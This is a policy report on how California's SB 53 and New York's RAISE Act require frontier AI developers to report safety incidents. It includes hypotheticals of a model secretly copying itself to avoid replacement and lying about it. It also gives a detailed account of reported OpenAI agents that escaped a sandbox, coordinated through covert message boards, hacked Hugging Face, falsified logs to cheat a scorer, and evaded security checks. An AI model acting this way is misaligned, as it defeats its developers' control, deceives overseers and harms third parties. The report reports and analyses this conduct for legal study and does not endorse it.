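# Reporting frontier AI safety incidents to California and New York state agencies

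## The two laws, the companies they cover and the agencies that receive reports

California and New York were the first US states to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents to a state agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS).

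Both laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident", which they define by the same four categories. These range from a model theft that leads to someone's death to a model deceiving its own developer. Members of the public may report incidents too. The largest developers must also periodically send each agency a confidential summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California takes both incident reports and summaries through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page lists under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the agency's cybersecurity arm. Each agency must send its governor and legislature an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

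### Why the states want reports

Officials depend on what frontier AI companies choose to publish, because the companies hold the test results, usage logs and records of failures. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but found the reporting too uneven to protect the public. They wrote that timely incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerged.

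New York's lawmakers copied most of these findings into the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form. In their version of the sentence, reporting enables the government "to monitor effectively", with no mention of assessing or responding. The omission may matter little, because findings create no duties. Still, neither law contains a method for analyzing incident reports, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*.

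The gap in knowledge is probably widest before a model's release. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents being evaluated for their hacking abilities got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of those agents were instances of an unreleased research model, so an official who followed only product launches would have had no reason to know that the model existed.

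*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, makes the fullest argument for a reporting system. It calls such a system "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, and cites working examples such as health agencies' collection of reports of bad reactions to vaccines and the confidential aviation safety reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Designers of such a system must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may file one, and who receives the information.

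Bommasani and colleagues expect four benefits:

- Regulators learn about harms that nobody listed in advance, because a bad outcome triggers the report whatever its cause.
- Early reports prompt companies to fix a problem before it causes a costly accident, and pooled reports expose weaknesses that several systems share.
- Information reaches the companies and agencies that can act on it faster.
- The cost stays low, since a company bears it only when something happens and the agency does not have to inspect anyone continuously.

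They also describe what can go wrong. Agencies can overlook important reports among the rest if the criteria are too loose, and miss new dangers if they are too tight. Agencies also need staff who can investigate. The estimated cost to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports is billions of dollars over ten years. That estimate seems at odds with the promise of low cost, although CISA's system serves critical infrastructure across the whole country and a state AI office would hear from a handful of companies. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory.

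Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and widening the criteria as reports came in. They suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies widen the criteria themselves. California's SB 53 starts with a narrow set of harms, but only the legislature can change its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but it is not required to review the definition of "critical safety incident". New York came closer to the advice, because DIGIT may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

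### The models and companies the laws cover

The New York definitions repeat California's almost word for word. Both laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model during reinforcement learning.

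A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Whether an unfinished model counts depends on the computing power the developer intends to use. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds the threshold. Other frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but they need not send the state internal-use summaries or publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

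Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the act would seem to cover a San Francisco company whose chatbot New Yorkers use. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

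Neither statute names a company. When Newsom signed SB 53, Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as developers the law would bind. For New York, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register. These are journalists' readings, but they are unlikely to be disputed. The first official list will come from New York, where large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and DIGIT must publish the names of those that file. Smaller frontier developers will not appear on that list, and SB 53 set up no register in California.

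This matters because outsiders cannot easily check how much computing power went into a model. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell whether a company was breaking the rule or was not covered by it. The researchers also advised against using training compute as the only test, since it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. They were wary of tests based on company size too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential model. California's lawmakers partly accepted this point in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

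### What the laws mean by catastrophic risk

Two of the four incident categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

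1. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and the act is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks that come from information anyone could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. They also exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. If a model's failure reduced a company's market value by $20 billion and had no other effect, the loss would not count toward the $1 billion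 threshold.

The wording is narrower than it may look, and lawmakers tightened it after an earlier draft. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a bill that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That language would have covered a model that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 firms over several months. Under the final text, someone would have to argue that the 2,000 thefts were one incident. The July draft also covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law requires the absence of meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model through each step probably falls outside the second item on the list, however large the damage. Lawmakers also broadened the definition by halving the threshold for deaths or serious injuries,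 which was more than 100 in the July draft.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to two matching laws

Both laws descend from SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe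 before acting.

That month Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on the subject: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the California Report on 17 June. It took no position on any particular bill, but Wiener used its recommendations as the basis for SB 53.

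Under the July version of SB 53, developers would have reported critical safety incidents to the state Attorney General, who could also have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation. By September the Attorney General had lost both roles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes Cal OES as the recipient of reports and the Department of Technology as an adviser on definitions. The Attorney General kept the power to sue for penalties, so Cal OES receives the reports but does not enforce the duty to file them.

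The September analysis lists other concessions to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. He had criticized the focus on the largest models a year earlier, and SB 53 kept that focus, but the burden on developers now consisted mostly of publishing and reporting.

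New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, and it had a broader definition of reportable incidents and higher fines than the present law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that makes changes the legislature has agreed with the governor. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one based on SB 53, with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that Hochul's side saw the California model as less likely to provoke a backlash from industry.

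New York gave responsibility for handling reports to a new office with power to make rules, while California relied on existing agencies. Unlike California's law, New York's adds no protections for whistleblowers, perhaps because the state's general whistleblower law may already apply.

### What applies when

Throughout 2026, only the California channel has been open, while New York has been preparing. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and registration opened on 10 November. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cal OES's first annual summary is due the same day, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature.

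| Date | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | |
| 27 March 2026 | | Hochul signs the amendment that replaces the original RAISE Act |
| 10 November 2026 | | DIGIT opens registration for large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2027 | First annual summary due from Cal OES; first recommendations on definitions due from the Department of Technology | RAISE Act takes effect; developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT; registration deadline |
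| 1 January 2028 | Second annual summary due | First annual summary due from DIGIT |

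## What counts as a critical safety incident

The four categories of critical safety incident read the same in the California Legislature's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's bill. A frontier developer must report an event that fits any one of them:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model.
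2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it, and only if the way the model goes about it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

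Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. The developer initially decides whether an event qualifies, with little official guidance. Cal OES's reporting page refers readers to the text of the bill and offers no examples.

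SB 53 started out with a wider definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its July 2025 analysis:

| Category | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights accessed, altered or copied | Any such event | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | Same words, but with a new definition of catastrophic risk |
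| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

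SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers keeps part of the wider version in its own definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not require a company to report anything.

### Injuries from stolen weights or loss of control

In these two categories, an injury to one person is enough to make an incident reportable, even if it is not serious, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths and serious injuries. Property damage does not count toward either category. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a factory. If a worker breaks a wrist as a result, the developer must report the incident. If nobody is hurt, the factory's losses do not make the incident reportable unless they amount to catastrophic harm.

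Connecting an injury to stolen weights may be difficult. A thief can run the copied model on private computers, where the developer cannot see what it does, and the injury may come months later in another country. The thief may also have retrained the model by then. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked lawmakers to clarify that a developer's obligations do not cover models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The final definition contains no such exception.

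New York Governor Hochul seems to have assumed that incidents with modified models can be reportable. In her memo on signing the act, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she wrote that a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

Neither law defines "loss of control." The committee's September analysis, summarizing an international report on AI safety, describes it as models operating in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer. By that description, almost any injury caused by an AI agent working unsupervised would count. A company might prefer a narrower meaning, in which it has lost control only if it tried to stop the model and could not. Arnold and Llerena think defining the term requires knowing how much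 time and effort the company needed to stop the harm or regain control.

Whether a developer must report a fairly ordinary accident can depend on which of the two meanings applies. For example, if an agent directing warehouse robots injured someone and a supervisor switched it off a second later, the developer would have to report the accident under the wider meaning but probably not under the narrower one.

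### How much harm a catastrophic risk must cause

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. It is unclear whether the harm in the second category must itself be that large, or whether it is enough that a model created such a risk and some harm followed.

Suppose a model gives a terrorist expert-level help in making a nerve agent. He releases it in a crowded station, but his equipment jams and the gas injures 12 people instead of hundreds. The other three categories do not apply, since nobody stole any weights, the developer can still switch the model off, and the model did not deceive the developer. The developer must therefore report the attack if any harm is enough, but not if the harm must exceed the catastrophic threshold.

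The wording favors the stricter reading. In ordinary usage, a risk materializes when the feared event happens, and both laws define that event by its size. Lawmakers also wrote "death or bodily injury" into two of the other categories, so they could have set a low threshold here too. Arnold and Llerena adopt the stricter reading without discussing the alternative, describing the harm requirements as ranging from a bodily injury up to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

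The looser reading fits the purpose of the law better. The category mentions only "harm", without a number, and SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. According to the committee's September analysis, the reporting system is meant to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. A duty to report that begins only with the 51st casualty would do little to achieve this. But the looser reading would require the developer to judge how bad the event could have been, which is difficult. In the station example, someone would need to estimate how many people a working device would have injured.

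The stricter reading seems more likely to prevail because the looser one stretches the meaning of "materialization". A careful company might still report doubtful cases, because SB 53 has no penalty for an unnecessary report, but the Attorney General can sue a company that fails to make a required one.

Under the text of the laws, a catastrophic risk involves mass casualties or damage arising from one of three kinds of conduct: help with weapons, autonomous crime or evasion of control. A model that helps with a weapon therefore creates a catastrophic risk only if harm on that scale is a foreseeable and material possibility. Some summaries make the threshold look lower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists mass casualties and the three kinds of conduct as if each were a catastrophic risk by itself.

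### The conditions for reporting deception

A developer must report deception only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model used deceptive techniques.
2. It used them against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.
4. The manner in which it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

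Deception by an AI agent is hard to establish, and Arnold and Llerena call it notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on the agent's intentions. An agent that gets around a restriction may be hiding what it does, or it may be using every available means to finish its task. Altered logs or a false account of what the agent did would be better evidence of deception than the fact that it got around a restriction.

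Because the model must act against its developer, deceiving anyone else does not count. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to process loans, and the model falsifies the records that bank staff use to supervise it. The model has subverted the bank's monitoring, but its developer has nothing to report unless the model also deceived the developer. Even deceiving the developer is not always enough. A model that falsely tells one of its developer's engineers that it has tested some code has deceived the developer, but it may not have subverted any control.

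Developers and outside testers deliberately give models a reason to deceive, to see what they will do. The exception for evaluations is sensible because companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report to the state every time a model deceived in such a test. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", so deception that turns up in a test of something else may still count. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about the hacking evaluation that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

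They consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. A single deception inside a company is far from causing 50 casualties, and even if it reveals a dangerous new ability, most improvements in AI models also increase what could go wrong. Neither law specifies a baseline for measuring the increase. A developer that already expected its model to deceive could argue that one more instance doesn't show an increase in risk, while a developer that had thought its model honest would have to report the same event. If companies reason this way, those with the most worrying models will report the fewest incidents.

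Arnold and Llerena also object that the condition puts things in the wrong order, because often nobody can tell whether an incident points to greater danger until someone has investigated it. In their view, the purpose of a report is to produce that information. Reporting also depends on the developer noticing the deception, so the state is less likely to hear about models that are better at deceiving their developers.

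### Five hypothetical cases

The following cases are invented, and the answers are the same in both states.

If hackers copy the weights of a company's most capable model and nobody is killed or injured, the developer does not have to report the theft. This is true even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because catastrophic risk concerns harm from something a model does, and people carried out the theft. The developer must report the theft if it learns that the hackers have used the model to injure someone, but that could be a year later.

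If a model running without human supervision carries out a cyberattack that costs its victims $300 million, the developer probably does not have to report it. The loss-of-control category does not cover financial losses, and $300 million is well below the catastrophic threshold. The attack could qualify under the looser reading of catastrophic harm, but only if it carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage, perhaps because it was still spreading quickly when engineers stopped it. If the attack disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the loss-of-control category would probably apply.

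If a user gets expert-level help from a model in making a poison gas, and the police arrest him before he can release it, the developer has nothing to report to the state. A catastrophic risk may well have existed, but no harm resulted from it, so the case does not qualify under either reading. This may surprise some of the people who worked on the bill, because the committee's September analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that developers must immediately report to law enforcement. Under the final text, that duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and help with a weapon that has harmed nobody does not fit any of the four categories.

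Testers might tell a model that a new version will soon replace it and leave it with access to the new version's server. If the model copies itself there and denies having done so, the developer does not have to report the result, however alarming, because the testers designed the evaluation to elicit this kind of behavior. The committee's September analysis mentions a real experiment with a similar outcome, in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for its successor.

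If the same model copied itself to the same server and denied it while helping engineers with routine maintenance, the evaluation exception would no longer apply, and the developer would probably have to report the incident even though it harmed nobody. A model that secretly copies itself is harder to shut down, and evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could still argue that the incident did not demonstrate a material increase in risk, because the copy sat idle on the developer's own server and endangered no one.

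### The broader trigger in New York's 2025 bill

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report every "safety incident". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the term covered any known case of "critical harm". It also covered four kinds of event, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

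- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

An earlier version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website listed only the four kinds of event, so lawmakers later added actual critical harm.

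Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The casualty threshold was twice that of the present law, but the reporting trigger was much broader because an event only had to be evidence that such harm had become more likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the amendments Hochul negotiated replaced critical harm with California's catastrophic risk standard. They also removed the list of early warnings.

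Most of the five hypothetical cases would probably have been reportable under the 2025 bill:

| Case | Present laws | 2025 New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | No | Probably, as theft of weights |
| Model-run cyberattack costing $300 million | Probably not | Probably, as autonomous behavior or unauthorized use |
| Would-be poisoner caught in time | No | Probably, if breaking the company's terms is unauthorized use |
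| Deception in a test built to find it | No | Possibly, since the definition had no exception for evaluations |
| The same deception in ordinary internal use | Probably | Probably, as autonomous behavior or a failure of controls |

Every answer in the right-hand column depends on a judgment about whether the event provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to ensure their staff could tell a technical bug from a safety incident in time to meet the bill's 72-hour deadline. That might have been difficult, because an agent doing something nobody asked for can be a bug or a safety incident.

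### The argument over requiring harm

One argument for a narrow trigger is clarity. A company can usually establish whether someone has died or been injured, but people disagree about whether an event has made a catastrophe more likely. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar argument against SB 53's whistleblower rules. They wrote that researchers experimenting in new areas may differ significantly over which actions constitute a risk, and they asked for a bright line.

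A narrow trigger also keeps down the number of reports. AI models misbehave often, mostly in ways that endanger no one. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead took a screenshot of a fake version. If companies reported all such behavior as a precaution, a small state office could easily miss a serious report. This is partly why Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting narrowly.

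These arguments have some force, but the present definition is less clear than they imply. Lawyers can disagree about what loss of control means, how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause, and when deception demonstrates increased risk. Each report is also a small burden, since a developer need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In doubtful cases, deciding whether to report may take longer than writing the report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a requirement this light can cover a wider range of events, and that lawmakers should reserve narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

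Their main objection is that a state learns little if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, because the government and the public will already know about it. The objection is strongest for catastrophic harm, since officials would hear about 51 deaths without a company report. It is weaker for a single death or injury, because a report would tell the state the cause. A patient's death during a cyberattack, for example, might make the news without anyone outside the company knowing that a stolen or uncontrolled model was responsible.

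Even a useful report of this kind arrives after someone has been hurt. Neither law requires developers to report stolen weights or a poisoner caught before harming anyone, which are the AI equivalents of near misses in aviation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the July 2026 break-in.

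A harm requirement does not always make the reporting duty clearer. A company that has confirmed the theft of its model weights can report it without estimating anyone's risk of death. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required the company to report the theft. The final law requires a report only if the theft later injures someone, which the company may never find out.

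## The OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in and why no report was due

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they reached the internet anyway. No person directed the attack. Cal OES later took the position that OpenAI did not have to report it.

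### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent attacks a program through a specified weakness and retrieves hidden data to prove the attack worked. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. It began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack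 on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Most of the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work. They wrongly assumed it would read the logs of their actions to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They aimed to learn more about the program from data stored at Hugging Face. The attack peaked on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

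Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

### What METR agreed not to examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

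METR agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised the company's security, and how well the company had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. The investigators also did not study whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training.

These limits matter because the trouble began before the attack on Hugging Face and continued after it. At Black Hat, a security conference in August, OpenAI staff said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI had known and when.

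### The three categories that require harm

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. Nobody reported a death or injury, so the break-in could not qualify as a theft of model weights or as a loss of control, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the everyday sense. The known damage was far below $1 billion, and even if any harm were enough under the second category, someone would still have to show that the attack carried a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe.

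That leaves deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena considered its conditions in July, when little was known about the agents' behavior. They thought the break-in might meet some of them but doubted that it met all. METR's report, published a month later, changes parts of their analysis.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Arnold and Llerena held that the agents' conduct could be read as deception, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, or simply as the use of every available means to solve the task. Public accounts at the time did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

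METR found that agents had falsified parts of the logs of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their logs. These findings make an innocent explanation harder to defend.

However, the deception must be against the developer and aimed at its controls or monitoring. Whenever METR's investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its log, its aim was to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on an exam, and that a program that grades a model neither restrains nor monitors it. But OpenAI was running the exam, and false entries would also have misled its staff, who would have relied on the same logs to find out what the agents had done.

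The agents' efforts to get past automated security checks are probably better evidence, because such checks are controls in the ordinary sense. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading them, and that some of the checks were OpenAI's own.

Deception of people was rare, and the clearest examples targeted Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description. This deception does not count under SB 53 because it targeted Hugging Face, which had not developed the model.

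OpenAI could also argue that the agents had practiced a deceptive technique without using it against anyone. All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the scorer never read the logs. But SB 53 does not require the deception to succeed. METR also warned that it could have missed more skillful falsification. It had delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

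### Whether the evaluation exception applied

The San Francisco broadcaster KQED gave a simpler explanation in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, writing that no report was due because SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". This overstates the exception, which applies only to the deception category. OpenAI could not have relied on the exception if an agent under evaluation had injured someone.

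Even for deception, the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena point out that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skills on a specific task in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, not an attack on a real company.

METR's findings support them. Agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The impossible tasks, which led many agents to cheat, were an accident. OpenAI could reply that anyone who tests hacking skills with the filters off should expect some rule-breaking, but expecting a behavior is different from designing a test to produce it. The exception could hardly apply to the message boards that agents had used since May, because those agents were in training.

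### Whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe

On the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, Arnold and Llerena stressed that the break-in had caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they considered far short of mass casualties.

Some of METR's findings make the risk look greater. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board took part. Many recognized that they were going beyond their task. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The break-in also involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

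The break-in did not cause a catastrophe of the size the law describes, so the state would have to argue that similar behavior foreseeably could. That is plausible, since agents that can take over part of one company's systems might do the same to a hospital or a power company. But these agents were mostly looking for information about a test, and a few showed restraint. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when a different agent objected. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

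The wording creates a further difficulty because the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk. The agents' most alarming act was attacking Hugging Face, which was not their developer. Their clearest deception of OpenAI consisted of small tests on logs. OpenAI's lawyers would want to consider the two separately. Lawyers for the state would say that both belonged to one project, in which agents worked together to make their own records unreliable, and that unreliable records make any later loss of control harder to detect.

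OpenAI's argument seems closer to the text of the law. OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in, but the case that it did became stronger after METR's investigation. The answer would have been the same in New York if the RAISE Act had already been in force.

The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems might have been a better candidate for a report, because any deception would have been against the developer, as required. According to OpenAI's Black Hat presentation, agents had gained administrator rights over part of the company's infrastructure by 19 July. But METR did not examine these events, and it could not rule out that the agents had altered their logs by then.

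### The Assembly hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the break-in became public. A transcript appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified about systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had gained unauthorized access to real businesses. He said these incidents differed from ordinary cyber threats because there was no attacker. He acknowledged that the state knew about them from voluntary public disclosures.

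Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, asked Snow whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow did not give a number, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He did not say which condition the break-in failed to meet, and they did not discuss deception, the only category that could realistically have applied.

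Their exchange suggests that the law confuses even the people responsible for it. Bauer-Kahan misstated two of the reporting requirements, and Snow did not correct her. A company must report a loss of control that causes even one injury, but she said it had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. She also listed a spending threshold, but SB 53 has none for incident reports, and smaller frontier developers must file them too.

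Bauer-Kahan, the chair of a committee that had analyzed the bill, said it was no secret that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for harm. She may also have meant the threshold for computing power, which would make her criticism more serious, because a company below it has no duties under the law.

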